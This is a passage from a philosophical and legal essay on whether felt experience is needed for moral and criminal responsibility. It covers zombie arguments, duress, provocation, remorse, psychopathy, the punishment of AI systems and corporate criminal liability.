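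King and Carruthers side with Levy's critics. They cite research suggesting that the brain constantly compares unattended sights, sounds and memories with a person's goals and values, and brings the important ones to consciousness. This is how a party guest absorbed in one conversation hears her own name in another. A similar process may explain the forgotten anniversary. Perhaps the date on the calendar stirred the woman's memory, but she unconsciously evaluated the anniversary as less important than the evening she was planning, so it stayed out of mind. In that case, her husband may be right to complain that she did not care enough. He would have less reason to complain if urgent work had held her attention than if her fantasy football team had.

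King and Carruthers apply the same reasoning to parents who leave a child in a hot car. If the thought of the child was active but a meeting took the parent's attention instead, they say, the parent may have failed to show proper concern in the circumstances. But one such lapse, perhaps after a sleepless night, is weak evidence of how much a parent cares, because tired people can misjudge what matters to them. King and Carruthers concede that in most real cases nobody knows which memories were active.

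Their view would also distinguish two versions of the case of the roofer who forgot the foreman's warning about a school party because he was thinking about lunch. If the warning became active in his mind but thoughts of lunch displaced it, they would place him somewhere between recklessness and negligence. If it never became active, they would consider him less culpable.

This dispute is about how widely information must spread through a mind before its owner is responsible, not about whether the owner feels anything. A duplicate of a human that lacked felt experience would broadcast the same information through its mind and have the same competition for attention, so it would be responsible whenever its human counterpart was. King and Carruthers call the feel of experience arguably irrelevant to the topic, and Levy says that zombies "lack nothing in the way of awareness".

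### The zombie argument

Levy's reason for leaving feeling out is an argument about zombies. Madva (2019), in *Equal Rights for Zombies?*, sets it out in five steps:

1. Zombies have no felt experience.
2. Nothing that human beings can do is beyond a zombie.
3. Some of the things that human beings can do, such as deliberating and controlling themselves, are enough to make them morally responsible.
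4. So zombies can also do enough to be morally responsible.
5. So felt experience is not necessary for moral responsibility.

The argument assumes that people are sometimes responsible, which Levy does not believe. This does not weaken the argument, because the question is what would make someone responsible, whether or not anyone is.

Madva objects that the claim "zombies can do everything we can do" begs the question. The word "do" can be read in two ways. If it covers only what a functional description covers, zombies can do everything we can by definition, but the claim that we do enough to be responsible then assumes that responsibility requires nothing beyond function. If "do" also covers feeling sorry and feeling grateful, perhaps we do enough to be responsible, but zombies cannot do all of it. On either reading, Levy needs an argument for one of the premises and has not given it.

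Levy could reply that zombies seem able to satisfy almost any set of sufficient conditions for moral responsibility that philosophers have proposed. This argument challenges people who already explain responsibility by deliberation and self-control and have never thought about feeling, but it gives the many philosophers whose theories start from feeling no reason to accept it.

### Dishing it out and taking it

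Most of these theories go back to P. F. Strawson's essay *Freedom and Resentment* (1962). Strawson was answering people who feared that nobody could be responsible if earlier events caused every human act, and he told them to look at how people hold one another responsible. If you think your neighbour broke your window out of spite, you resent it, but the resentment fades if you learn that he slipped on ice. Strawson called responses like resentment, gratitude and forgiveness "reactive attitudes". We have them in response to the good or ill will that people show one another, and he thought no theory about the causes of behaviour could show them to be a mistake. Sometimes we suspend them and take what he called the objective attitude, treating a person as someone to manage, as a nurse might treat a delirious patient who hits her.

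Madva argues that almost anyone who follows Strawson should deny that zombies can be responsible. The reactive attitudes consist partly of feelings, such as resentment or the hurt of being blamed, and a zombie has no feelings. It does not care whether people wish it well or ill, and it feels no good or ill will that others could care about. Madva finds it absurd to praise or blame such a being wholeheartedly, and equally absurd to let it blame others when it cannot take blame itself. Kenneth Einar Himma similarly argues about computers that praise and punishment are rational responses only to beings that can experience states like pride and shame.

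Strawson's observations do not by themselves show that resentment is misplaced when a duplicate neighbour, who feels nothing, breaks your window. You can still feel the resentment. The argument also needs the premise that resentment makes sense only if its target can feel something in return. Madva supports this premise by saying that he cannot see how anyone could deserve praise without being able to feel what praise is like. But people often blame the dead, and they resent strangers who will never know about it. Madva could answer that the dead and the strangers were at least able to feel when they acted.

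Alternatively, blaming someone may mainly mean making demands on him. If your neighbour breaks your window, you want him to admit what he did, pay for the glass and leave your windows alone. A duplicate of him without experience could meet all of these demands or refuse to. The duplicate is a suitable target if blame consists of such demands, but not if the point of blame is to make a wrongdoer feel bad.

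Madva is surprised that Levy overlooks all this, since Levy ties responsibility to the reactive attitudes. To be consistent, Levy would probably have to say that those attitudes need not be felt. A duplicate could then resent you by keeping its distance, demanding an apology and relenting once it got one. Asking whether this is resentment or only an imitation is much like asking whether the duplicate's plans are real intentions.

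Imagining an encounter with a zombie may not help to settle whether moral responsibility requires experience. Madva predicts that if we met one, we would sooner doubt the scientist who told us it felt nothing than stop sympathising with or resenting it. He thinks only conclusive proof would move us to the objective stance, and that it should. If people find it so hard to believe that a zombie feels nothing, their reactions to one are poor evidence for either side.

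### Vera's inverted feelings

Madva imagines a woman called Vera to show that feeling matters even when function stays the same. Vera functions exactly as other people do, but blame gives her the warm glow that others get from praise, and praise stings. She still hangs her head when a friend scolds her and smiles at compliments, so none of this shows in her behaviour.

Madva thinks Vera is less responsible than other people for acting badly. He would resent her less for her failures and admire her more for her successes.

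Vera gets less blame but more credit, which does not fit a simple loss of responsibility. A man who gives away his savings during a manic episode deserves less admiration for his generosity, just as he would deserve less blame for gambling the money away. We give people less blame and more credit when doing the right thing is harder for them than usual. A man with a bad back who helps his neighbour carry a sofa is fully responsible for helping, and we admire him because he did it even though it hurt.

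People can also deserve less blame for failing to behave well if doing so would have hurt them, since we would forgive the same man for staying at home. So Madva could fairly say that Vera's feelings affect how much blame she deserves. But this would not help him with zombies, because a zombie is never hurt by behaving well and so could not use this excuse.

It is also unclear whether Vera's case makes sense. Because she functions like everyone else, she tries to avoid the glow and works hard to earn the sting. It is then difficult to say what would make the glow pleasant. Madva admits that the case may be hard to conceive, because pleasure and displeasure are more closely tied to action than colour experiences are.

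### Zed's apology

Madva's other character, Zed, has ordinary feelings except during bouts of "inzombia", when he experiences nothing but acts as usual. If you asked him during a bout, he would insist that nothing was wrong. Suppose Zed cheated you out of some money and, after years of silence, comes to apologise. He tears up, his voice shakes, and you forgive him. Later you discover that he was having a bout and felt nothing. Madva doubts whether Zed really apologised, and expects you to feel cheated and perhaps to want to have the conversation again.

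Most people would probably feel cheated, because the remorse they thought they saw was missing. People care a great deal about remorse, as they do about affection, and a friendship in which nobody felt either would be a poor one. But an apology is more than a display of remorse. Zed admitted what he had done, and if he also promised to pay you back, you can hold him to that promise. His lack of remorse does not show that he was not responsible for what he said.

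Suppose Zed does something worse during a bout. He finds your diary, considers how much its contents would hurt you, sells it to a newspaper and wipes his fingerprints off the drawer. If you learned that he felt nothing at the time, you would still think he was to blame, and you might even think him colder. So Zed's case seems to show that we care whether our friends feel anything, but it gives little reason to think that he had to feel anything to be responsible.

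Madva can accept this verdict on the diary, because he distinguishes between being responsible for a particular act and being a responsible agent. He doubts that an act must come with a feeling to be blameworthy. He mainly claims that a being incapable of feeling would not be a candidate for blame, much as a six-year-old is not a candidate for a murder conviction. Zed is a candidate because he can feel things between bouts, but the duplicate roofer is not.

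This position is harder to attack, but it needs an explanation of why the ability to feel matters. A six-year-old is not a candidate for moral responsibility because he may not understand death or be able to control his temper, and those abilities might have stopped him from doing harm. The ability to feel, by contrast, would not have changed anything the duplicate did. King and Carruthers remark that requiring consciousness without saying why it matters would be disappointing as an explanation.

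Suppose that one of Zed's bouts without feeling begins on his fortieth birthday and never ends. He keeps his job, his friends notice nothing, and at forty-five he sells your diary. If blame requires that he can feel at the time, he stopped being eligible for it on his birthday, and nobody, including Zed, could have known. That is possible, since undetectable facts can matter, but it is a strange way to lose responsibility. If it is enough that he used to feel, perhaps because his feelings taught him what hurts people, then what he learned is what matters, and he might have learned it in some other way.

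Madva's explanation is that zombies have nothing at stake in morality, because nothing that happens to them feels good or bad. But a zombie has plans, and other people can wreck them. In *Once More, Without Feeling*, Mogensen (2025) argues that a being without emotions, for whom life could not go well or badly, might still be owed respect for its choices. If he is right, such a being does have something at stake, but he leaves open whether it could be autonomous without any experience.

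### Ordinary judgments about unfeeling machines

In a 2015 paper, Joshua Shepherd tested what people without philosophical training think about this question. He asked participants to imagine humanoid machines that acted just like humans but had no conscious sensations, including pain and emotion. According to Madva, participants tended to agree that such machines were conceivable, but thought they would lack free will and would not be morally responsible for acting badly. They thought humanoid machines with conscious experience would be responsible.

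The contrast shows that participants did not excuse the unfeeling machines merely for being machines. But they may have assumed that the machines also lacked knowledge, because in everyday speech someone who is not conscious does not know what he is doing. Both Levy and Madva would excuse a machine that did not know what it was doing. To test whether the lack of feeling alone mattered, researchers could first ask participants whether the machine knew that it was hurting someone, then check whether those who said yes still excused it.

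King and Carruthers think Shepherd's findings leave it unclear how people's judgments about responsibility depend on their judgments about experience, or how the findings apply to awareness of information. They add that even if most people consider experience necessary for responsibility, it might be necessary only because of its connection with something else.

Madva reports that participants in Sytsma and Machery (2012) sometimes judged that a being with sophisticated thoughts but an impoverished capacity for experience deserved significant moral consideration. He replies that the beings in their stories had some experience. The studies also concerned how people ought to treat a being, which need not settle whether it can be guilty. People generally think it is wrong to hurt babies, for example, but don't blame babies for what they do.

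### A robot with everything except feeling

In *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, Semler (2025) argues that a being without experience can be a candidate for blame. She imagines a team that can give a robot any sophisticated capacity except felt experience. She thinks the team could build a moral agent, which is roughly an entity that can act from moral reasons and be morally responsible for what it does. On her account, a moral agent must be able to act intentionally, use moral concepts, respond to moral reasons and understand morality, and none of these abilities depends on felt experience.

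Her case for unfelt action resembles functional accounts of intention. A teacher, for example, can want a marker for the whiteboard without feeling any longing for it.

The teacher wants the marker for a further purpose, however, and it is less obvious how an unfelt desire could be the final reason for an act. Mogensen discusses Warren Quinn's example of a man who turns on every radio he finds off. He does not enjoy it or think any good will come of it. His disposition explains why he turns the knob, but it does not make the act sensible. One might worry that all of a robot's desires would be like this. Declan Smithies thinks the man lacks a felt desire, while Quinn thinks he lacks the belief that his act leads to something good. Mogensen argues that either would be enough to make the act sensible. If so, a robot that helps a stranger because it judges helping to be good is not like the radio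 man.

A toddler can act, but has no moral concepts. Semler holds that having a concept means being able to use it accurately and, for moral concepts, with some sophistication. Her robot would not know how pain feels, but it would know that creatures in pain want the pain to stop and that causing pain is bad. She discusses Rodogno's comparison of the concept of wrongness to the concept of red. In Rodogno's example, a blind woman with a device that measures light frequencies could not fully grasp why certain colours make people happy or calm, because that depends on how the colours look. Semler replies that the woman could still learn which colours calm people, and that it would be too strict to say she has no concept of colour.

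Responding to moral reasons involves noticing them, counting them as reasons and acting on them. In Semler's example, a man called Aleks can take a quick path home and injure a bystander, or take a slow path and injure nobody. He has to notice the danger, treat it as a reason against the quick path and take the slow one. He must also be the sort of agent who would take the quick path if it were clear. Carissa Véliz objects that a moral agent has to "feel the pull" of such reasons. Semler answers that people sometimes do the right thing when they feel no pull, or when their feelings pull the other way.

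Madva has a better version of this worry. As Levy himself has written, human reasoning relies on emotion to make a few options stand out from countless others. A zombie would need something unfelt that did the same job, and Madva cannot see why the zombie should earn moral credit for the result. He compares it to ketchup, which deserves no credit for getting out of the bottle. But a duplicate Aleks, unlike ketchup, would respond to reasons. It would change its route if the bystander moved, and change back if she returned. That difference is functional, so it will not persuade anyone who thinks that no amount of function is enough for moral credit.

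Semler recognises this limit. She does not expect to convince philosophers whose theories of responsibility centre on emotion, and she grants that some kinds of praise would be pointless if their purpose was to make the robot happy. She aims her argument at people who explain responsibility in terms of reasons and understanding, who would have to say which of these abilities the robot lacks.

### Understanding cruelty without having been hurt

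A robot could apparently understand why an act is wrong, because this kind of understanding involves abilities to reason. Semler adopts Hills's account, on which someone who understands why an act is wrong can follow an explanation of it, explain it in her own words and work out what to say about similar cases. Understanding is still the ability that the robot seems most likely to lack, since an agent could follow moral rules without knowing the reasons for them.

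Shepherd and Levy retell a case by Preston Werner in which Norma and Pathos both see some young people pouring petrol on a cat. Norma reacts strongly, but Pathos, who has an empathic disorder, does not. Werner argues that Norma perceives the badness of burning the cat and Pathos misses it. Yet Pathos can see what is about to happen, knows that fire hurts cats and can call the police. Perception is also not always enough. One man shooting another in an alley may look the same whether it is murder or self-defence, so Norma would have to find out why he fired.

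Pathos presumably knows what pain is from his own life, whereas a functional duplicate has never felt pain. The duplicate can still tell us that setting fire to a cat is crueller than frightening it, and that laughing at the cat makes things worse. Its answers match a human being's in every case. A natural explanation of why it is wrong to burn the cat is that burning feels terrible, and the duplicate would say so too, although it has never felt anything terrible.

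A duplicate that cannot feel pain resembles Mary, the scientist in Frank Jackson's thought experiment who knows every physical fact about colour but has lived her whole life in a black-and-white room. Jackson asked whether she would learn something new on first seeing red. Semler points out that Mary already seems to have the concept of red. Even if she does, she could still lack a full understanding of it. If the duplicate became able to feel pain, it would presumably learn how pain feels, which is a large part of what makes cruelty wrong. So the duplicate may know that cruelty is wrong without fully understanding why.

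Semler replies that people understand many wrongs they have never suffered. Someone who has never been a refugee can grasp that being one matters morally. People cannot learn what depression is like from ordinary sadness. Nobody can imagine how it feels to be an injured octopus, but we know it is wrong to injure one. She concludes that this moral understanding does not come from our own experience.

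These examples show that a person can understand a particular kind of suffering without having felt it, but everyone in them has felt something, so they don't show that one could understand suffering without having felt anything. Véliz argues that a moral agent needs only some sense of what pleasure and pain are, which it can then extend to other cases. Our view of octopuses arguably supports her, since we think it wrong to hurt an octopus because we suppose that its pain is bad in roughly the way ours is, however alien it may be in other respects.

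Semler admits that she has no example of moral understanding without any experience, and that her claim is partly speculative. She asks her opponents to explain why a little first-hand pain should provide an understanding that no amount of knowledge about pain can. The comparison with Mary suggests an explanation, since people may learn one fact about pain, how bad it feels, only by feeling it.

Even so, a person can be to blame without understanding everything about the wrong he does. Madva asks how a zombie could be to blame for hurting his feelings if it does not understand what feelings are. One answer is that it knows enough to have a reason to stop. It knows that he will cry, lose sleep and avoid its company, and that he badly wants it to leave him alone. Some people are born unable to feel pain, and we would not accept that as an excuse if one of them set fire to a cat. He would have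 felt fear and grief, though, so Véliz could say that he knows what suffering is.

A person's first-hand experience seems to affect how much blame they deserve, not whether they deserve any. A young man who has never lost anyone behaves badly if he mocks a widow at her husband's funeral, but a widower who did the same would behave worse, because he would know exactly what he was doing to her. If the same scale extends to the duplicate, which has no experience at all, then it deserves some blame for burning the cat, but less than someone who remembers being in pain. Anyone who thinks it deserves none has to explain why the difference between very little experience and none matters so much more than the difference between a great deal and very little.

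## Feelings in excuses, blame and punishment

The Model Penal Code's definitions of purpose, knowledge and recklessness mention almost no feelings, but other parts of criminal law do. Rules on duress refer to fear, rules on provocation refer to emotional disturbance, and judges consider remorse at sentencing. These rules matter once the prosecution has shown that the defendant meant to do what he did, so the law could treat the duplicate roofer differently from a human killer even if both had the same intention.

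### Fear under duress

Suppose a gang tells a roofer that it will break his daughter's legs unless he drops a slate on a rival's van, and he drops it. Under the Model Penal Code, he has a defence if he gave in to a threat of unlawful force that "a person of reasonable firmness in his situation would have been unable to resist". He need not have been afraid, so he could use the defence even if he calmly decided that his daughter mattered more than the van. If the gang had only threatened to burn his ladder, he would have no defence even if he panicked, because the threat has to be against a person.

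English law does mention fear. In *R v Graham* (1982), a man who had helped to kill his wife said that he was afraid of his violent flatmate. The Court of Appeal upheld his conviction and set out a test of whether the defendant had "good cause to fear" death or serious injury, and whether a sober person of reasonable firmness would have responded as he did. Having good cause to fear something depends on the evidence of danger, so a man on a rotten scaffold has good cause to fear a fall even if he feels no fear.

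A duplicate roofer would give in to the threat against its daughter for the same reasons as a human father. The case is less clear if the gang threatens to torture the duplicate itself. If the law excuses people because they cannot resist such threats, the duplicate qualifies, since it would give in at the same point. But if the law excuses them because nobody should have to endure agony to protect someone else's van, the duplicate has a weaker claim, because torture would damage its body without causing it pain. On this second view, experience matters because it makes the threatened harm worse, but the defendant still does not have to feel afraid when he gives in.

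### Anger and loss of control

In England and Wales, the Coroners and Justice Act 2009 replaced provocation with a defence called loss of control, which reduces murder to manslaughter. The defendant must have killed because he lost his self-control, and the loss must have had a "qualifying trigger". One trigger is fear of serious violence, and another is extremely grave words or conduct that gave him "a justifiable sense of being seriously wronged". The defence also requires that someone of the same age and sex, with normal tolerance and self-restraint, might have reacted similarly.

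The Act denies the defence to anyone who acted in "a considered desire for revenge". A man who has hated his neighbour for ten years and kills him according to plan may feel far more than a man who loses control, but he cannot use the defence because he kept control.

New York's law follows the Model Penal Code more closely and refers to "extreme emotional disturbance", without requiring a loss of control. A strong feeling is still not enough. In *People v. Casassa* (1980), a man obsessed with a woman who had rejected him stabbed her when she turned down a gift. The trial judge accepted that he was disturbed but thought his reaction was so peculiar to him that it had no reasonable explanation. New York's highest court upheld the murder conviction.

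Perhaps the law is lenient because some anger is partly justified. A father who attacks a man he has just caught abusing his child shows how much the child matters to him. A duplicate father would lose control at the same sight, and its attack would show the same priorities. The human father's anguish, which the duplicate does not share, is a reason to pity him more, and someone could argue that it is why we are merciful to him. But he had no less control than the duplicate did.

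### Remorse at sentencing

Courts come closest to asking about the feeling itself when they consider remorse. The Sentencing Council for England and Wales lists remorse as a reason to reduce a sentence if the court is satisfied that the offender is "genuinely remorseful". The United States federal guidelines give a reduction to a defendant who "clearly demonstrates acceptance of responsibility", for example by truthfully admitting the offence or paying compensation before being ordered to, both of which a duplicate could do.

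It is harder to say whether the duplicate's remorse would be genuine. Courts use the word "genuine" to rule out faked remorse, such as that of a burglar who weeps in court and jokes about the victim on the way back to prison. The duplicate would brood over the killing even when nobody was watching, and would turn down the next opportunity to hurt someone. If judges reward remorse because they expect remorseful people to behave better, they have as much reason to reward the duplicate's. But if they reward it because a remorseful offender has already begun to suffer for what he did, the duplicate would not qualify, because it feels no suffering.

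### Psychopathy

People with psychopathy are the closest human test case, because they show little guilt and, on the traditional view, little fear. Clinicians usually diagnose psychopathy with the psychologist Robert Hare's checklist, which scores twenty traits, including callousness, impulsiveness and lack of remorse. Psychopaths therefore lack guilt partly by definition.

The evidence about fear is more independent. In *A Study of Anxiety in the Sociopathic Personality* (1957), David Lykken had people learn a sequence of lever presses in which some wrong choices gave them an electric shock. The offenders closest to the classic description of a psychopath learned the sequence about as well as others, but were worse at avoiding the shocks. Hoppenbrouwers, Bulten and Brazil reviewed the later research in *Parsing Fear* (2016) and found evidence that psychopaths detect and respond to threats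 poorly. They found much weaker evidence that psychopaths feel less fear, so the main deficit may be functional.

Stephen Morse, who defends the law's requirement of a guilty mind, argued in *Psychopathy and Criminal Responsibility* (2008) that the law should excuse severe psychopaths. They know the rules and can avoid prison when it suits them, but without empathy or conscience they cannot grasp the main reasons for not hurting people. Neil Levy also doubts that psychopaths are morally responsible. His 2007 paper relied on research suggesting that they do not properly distinguish moral wrongs, such as hitting someone, from breaches of convention, such as talking in class.

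Later evidence weakened that argument. Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl (2012), in *Can Psychopathic Offenders Discern Moral Wrongs?*, asked 109 prisoners to sort wrongs of both kinds. They told the prisoners how many belonged in each group, so that nobody could look good by calling everything immoral. Prisoners with higher total psychopathy scores did no worse. Sorting wrongs correctly does not show that someone cares about them, so Morse could keep his view. The result weakens Levy's argument more, because that argument depends on what psychopaths know.

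The law mostly does not allow an excuse. The Model Penal Code's insanity defence covers people who lack substantial capacity to appreciate that their conduct is wrong or to obey the law, but it excludes any abnormality that appears only as repeated criminal or antisocial conduct.

The dispute is mainly about whether psychopaths can recognise moral reasons and act on them. Morse brings in feelings because he thinks people need empathy and the prospect of guilt to do this. The duplicate feels no guilt, but something in it holds it back whenever guilt would hold back its human counterpart. A psychopath presumably has plenty of feelings but lacks some of that restraint. An excuse for psychopaths would therefore not automatically extend to the duplicate, unless Morse's opponents are wrong and grasping a moral reason requires feeling.

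### Preventing further crimes

Whether the state should punish the duplicate depends on what punishment is for. *Punishing Artificial Intelligence* (Abbott and Sarch, 2019) lists retribution, deterrence, reform, locking offenders up so that they cannot commit more crimes, and expressing society's condemnation of what they did.

A cell would hold the duplicate roofer as securely as it would hold a human being. The threat of prison would also deter it, because it has plans for the next ten years and would work as hard as anyone to protect them. Neither incapacitation nor deterrence gives a court reason to treat it differently from a human being.

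Existing machines may not respond to threats in this way. Abbott and Sarch discuss Peter Asaro's objection that punishment deters only agents who can see that their own choices resemble those of someone the state has punished. In 2019 they thought that AI systems probably could not respond to punishment, though systems that could were possible in theory. But they pointed out that destroying a harmful system could still deter the people who build, own or use such systems. The punishment would then work through people, who have feelings, whether or not the machine does.

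If a sentence may not exceed what the offender deserves, the state may not execute someone for jaywalking, even if this would save lives by frightening other pedestrians. Abbott and Sarch see no reason to think this limit protects AI systems, which they take to have no feelings or well-being. They say this would change if the systems could feel pleasure and pain. Their reasoning makes an unfeeling being easier to punish, since it removes an objection to excessive penalties. It might allow a court to scrap the duplicate for jaywalking. Anyone who accepts Mogensen's suggestion that we might owe an unfeeling being respect for its choices would have grounds to object.

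### Deserving to feel guilty

Retribution is the aim of punishment that most plausibly requires experience. Some retributivists think it is good in itself that wrongdoers suffer in proportion to their desert. Others think offenders must lose something they were not entitled to, as Herbert Morris did in the 1960s when he argued that a criminal gains an unfair advantage over people who restrain themselves and that punishment removes it. A duplicate could gain and lose such an advantage even though it could not suffer.

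Andreas Brekke Carlsson connects suffering to blame itself. In *Blameworthiness as Deserved Guilt*, Carlsson wants to explain why people are blameworthy only for things over which they have direct or indirect control. His argument is roughly as follows:

1. To be blameworthy for something is to deserve to feel guilty about it.
2. Feeling guilty is painful.
3. Nobody deserves to suffer for something they could not control.
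4. So nobody is blameworthy for something they could not control.

According to Science Norway's account of the theory, blaming other people subjects them to this pain, so we should blame them only if they deserve it.

The duplicate roofer controlled its act, so it passes the test that Carlsson set out to explain. The first step is the problem, because the duplicate can never feel guilty. But people can deserve things they cannot receive, as a soldier who dies saving his friends deserves their thanks. Carlsson's theory excludes the duplicate only if nobody can deserve a feeling they could never have had, and that claim needs a separate argument.

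Portmore comes closer to supplying one in *Deserving to Suffer*. He defines guilt as the unpleasant experience of appreciating that one is apparently to blame for a wrong. He argues that wrongdoers owe it to their victims to hold themselves accountable, show the victims proper regard and appreciate the significance of what they did, and that they must feel guilt to do so. If people can owe only what they are able to give, the duplicate does not owe its victim's family guilt. But it could admit the killing, support the family and work out how much they had lost. Portmore would have to explain why these acts are inadequate without an unpleasant feeling. His best answer may be that nobody fully appreciates a terrible wrong unless thinking about it hurts them.

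*Blame, Deserved Guilt, and Harms to Standing* argues, by contrast, that blame does not presuppose that its target deserves to feel guilty, and need not aim at making anyone suffer. It also notes that Carlsson limits his claim to "accountability blame", which involves resentment, indignation and guilt. He does not extend it to "attributability blame", which roughly means judging that an act reveals a fault in the person. So even on Carlsson's theory, we could apparently judge that the killing reveals the duplicate's ruthlessness.

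In *The Boundaries of Blameworthiness*, Fazeli (2026) argues that wrongdoers become less blameworthy as they receive the moral harm they deserve, and that this can happen after they die. The dead presumably feel nothing, so the harm cannot consist only of painful guilt. If a dead man can receive it, perhaps because people stop honouring him, it is unclear why a duplicate could not.

### Understanding censure

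R. A. Duff, in *Punishment, Communication, and Community* (2001), treats punishment as a message to the offender. The court convicts him to tell him that he did wrong, then imposes a sentence, a burden that should keep his attention on the wrong, much as a penance does. Duff hopes that the offender will repent, change his ways and make peace with the people he hurt. Punishment cannot communicate anything to an offender who is unable to understand the message.

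The duplicate would understand the message well enough to dispute it, accept it or explain it to others, and would change its behaviour if persuaded. But Duff thinks of repentance as painful, and the duplicate would only behave as if it felt pain. This may not disqualify it, because Duff also holds that the state should address offenders as people who are free to reject what it tells them. A defiant murderer never repents, yet his punishment still censures him. Duff could reply that the defiant man is at least capable of repenting. The duplicate's case would then depend on whether repentance is possible without pain.

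### Machines that cannot suffer

In *Killer Robots* (2007), Robert Sparrow asked who would be responsible if a fully autonomous weapon committed a war crime. He argued that its programmers and commanders could not fairly be held responsible for choices they did not control. He argued that the machine could not be responsible either, because we can only hold something responsible if we could punish it, and we cannot punish something that cannot suffer. He concluded that it would be unethical to use such weapons in war.

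Abbott and Sarch give several replies to the claim about punishment. They start from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's definition, on which punishment "must involve pain or other consequences normally considered unpleasant". Because of the word "normally", a punishment need not be unpleasant to the person who receives it. Anders Breivik, who committed mass murder in Norway, wanted a prison sentence because it would serve his political aims, but prison was still a punishment. Being shut down might likewise count as a punishment for a machine that did not mind it.

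This reply is not entirely convincing, because prison is unpleasant for most beings like Breivik, whereas machines of the relevant kind may find nothing unpleasant. Abbott and Sarch therefore suggest that punishment has to damage the offender's interests, whether or not it hurts. Philippa Foot held that a plant has a good of its own because its parts have functions, so drought is bad for it. A machine might have interests in the same minimal sense. Joel Feinberg argued that plants have no real interests, because interests depend on desires and aims, which require something like belief. The duplicate would easily have interests on Foot's view, and would have them on Feinberg's too if it has beliefs.

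Abbott and Sarch also separate conviction from punishment. Even if nobody can punish a machine, a court might still convict it and so declare its conduct wrong. They argue that criminal culpability consists of showing too little regard for legally protected interests, and that it depends more on what someone's behaviour reveals than on private thoughts and feelings. A system that could take account of people's safety but gave it too little weight might be culpable in this legal sense, though they do not claim it would be morally responsible.

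One of their examples is Random Darknet Shopper, a program that artists gave $100 in bitcoin each week to spend in an online market. It bought Ecstasy and a Hungarian passport, which the artists put on display, and in 2015 Swiss police seized the program and its purchases. In that case, the artists could be held responsible. Abbott and Sarch are more concerned with what they call Hard AI Crimes, where no identifiable person acted culpably. They decide against punishing AI even for these. Punishing AI, they argue, would require radical changes to the law and might suggest that machines are equal to people, while modest changes to the crimes people can commit, and perhaps wider civil liability, would bring much the same benefits.

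### The desire to punish someone

People may want retribution even when they cannot find anyone who deserves it. In *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap*, Danaher (2016) calls this mismatch a retribution gap and argues that it is much harder to close than gaps in liability. If a self-driving car kills a pedestrian, an insurer can compensate the family, but they may still want someone punished. After a self-driving Uber killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018, people in a city near Phoenix threw rocks at self-driving vans and slashed their tyres, apparently in retaliation.

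A desire for retribution does not show that anyone deserves to suffer. *Debunking (the) Retribution (Gap)* (2020) questions the intuitions behind Danaher's gap, arguing that their origin gives us reason not to trust them. If that argument succeeds, the gap would still describe what people want, but a court would have less reason to fill it. Abbott and Sarch similarly warn that punishing machines to satisfy angry victims could resemble giving in to a mob.

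It is also unclear whether punishing a machine would satisfy victims. In *Till I can get my satisfaction*, Ungless, Horne and Ross (2025) call for research on what victims of AI harm want, and warn of a "satisfaction gap" if the law's response disappoints them. A widow who watches an engineer delete the program that killed her husband might feel relieved, or might feel that the court had mocked her. If she wanted the killer to suffer, learning that it felt nothing would presumably make her more likely to feel mocked.

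### Assets instead of pain

In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) set retribution aside and ask how the law could influence AI agents directly. They consider the objection that penalties work on people by frustrating their desires, frightening them and causing them pain, none of which would happen to an AI. They reply that for sanctions to work, a system need only pursue goals and adjust when circumstances change. A coding agent that finds one tool too slow tries another. Likewise, a competent agent will tend to obey the law if it learns that breaking it makes the agent less likely to reach its goal.

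However, the agent must have something to lose. Arbel and colleagues propose an "Algorithmic Corporation", or A-corp, a legal entity that people own and AI systems run. It could hold property, make contracts and be sued in its own name. Almost any goal requires resources, and an AI needs computing power to run at all, so AIs that depend on an A-corp's assets would have reason to protect them.

Suppose an A-corp runs delivery drones, and flying low over a playground would save it £10,000. There is a 10% chance that a drone will injure a child and that a court will order the A-corp to pay £200,000. The expected penalty is 0.1 × £200,000 = £20,000, which is more than the saving, so the drones should take the longer route. The penalty can deter the A-corp as long as its software takes into account that it will deliver fewer parcels without the money, even if the software feels no dread of the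 lawsuit.

The scheme could fail if the A-corp has too little money. If it has only £50,000, it can lose no more than that, so the same calculation gives an expected penalty of £5,000 and the low route pays. Arbel and colleagues favour limited liability, which normally protects owners from losing more than their investment. But they note that courts can already hold owners liable for giving a company too little capital, and would extend this liability if experience showed it was necessary.

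A penalty must also fall on the right agent. Arbel and colleagues imagine identical twins, Anna and Betty, whom nobody can tell apart. If Anna always takes the blame for what Betty does, and Betty does not care about Anna, punishment will never deter Betty. AI systems make this problem worse because they can copy themselves, divide up a task and disappear when it is finished. An A-corp would outlast them, and each action on its behalf would require a digital credential. The AI managing its assets would have reason to give credentials only to systems that shared that AI's goals. A fine would then reduce the resources available for those goals, even if the copy that caused the harm no longer existed.

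They also built a simulation in which language models changed their decisions as the legal penalties changed. The result supports their claim that sanctions can influence machines, but choices in a simulation are limited evidence of how a model would act over months with real money.

Sparrow could accept all of this and still deny that anyone had punished the drones. The A-corp would pay for injuries much as it pays for electricity, by weighing the cost against its goals. Arbel and colleagues do not need to disagree, because they say that their argument does not depend on AI systems being conscious or persons in any moral sense. They mention that *E. coli* bacteria swim towards nutrients and away from toxins. Changing the consequences of an action can influence a bacterium too, but nobody thinks that a bacterium deserves blame.

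## Corporations

For more than a century, courts have convicted companies of crimes that require a guilty mind. In 1909 the US Supreme Court upheld a railway company's conviction for giving secret rebates to sugar shippers, and treated the intentions of the company's agents as the company's own. Few people think that a railway company feels anything. Eric Schwitzgebel has argued that the United States is probably conscious if materialism is true, but that is a minority view. The philosopher Christian List, who believes that companies can have beliefs and aims of their own, argues tentatively that they have no felt experience.

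A company's conviction supports a functional account of guilt, and so helps answer the question of the duplicate roofer, only if the court found the guilty state in the way the company works. Courts have several methods of finding that state, and some involve attributing a human being's state of mind to the company.

### A bank that fails to report

Between May 1983 and July 1984, James McDonough made thirty-one cash withdrawals at one branch of the Bank of New England. Each time he gave a teller two to four cheques, each for less than $10,000, and received a single bundle of more than $10,000. Regulations required banks to report cash transactions above $10,000 within fifteen days, but the bank reported none of the withdrawals until May 1985, after a grand jury had subpoenaed it. According to the federal appeals decision *United States v. Bank of New England* (First Circuit, 1987), the jury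 convicted the bank of wilfully failing to file thirty-one reports but acquitted McDonough and two former head tellers accused of helping. The jury therefore attributed to the bank an intent that it did not find in any person on trial.

To compare the methods more easily, suppose that a customer at a simpler bank arrives every Friday with three cheques for $4,000 each and leaves with $12,000 in cash. The teller knows this but believes that the reporting limit applies to each cheque. A compliance clerk at head office knows that it applies to the total but has never heard of the customer. The bank files no report, and nobody there has ever thought that one was due.

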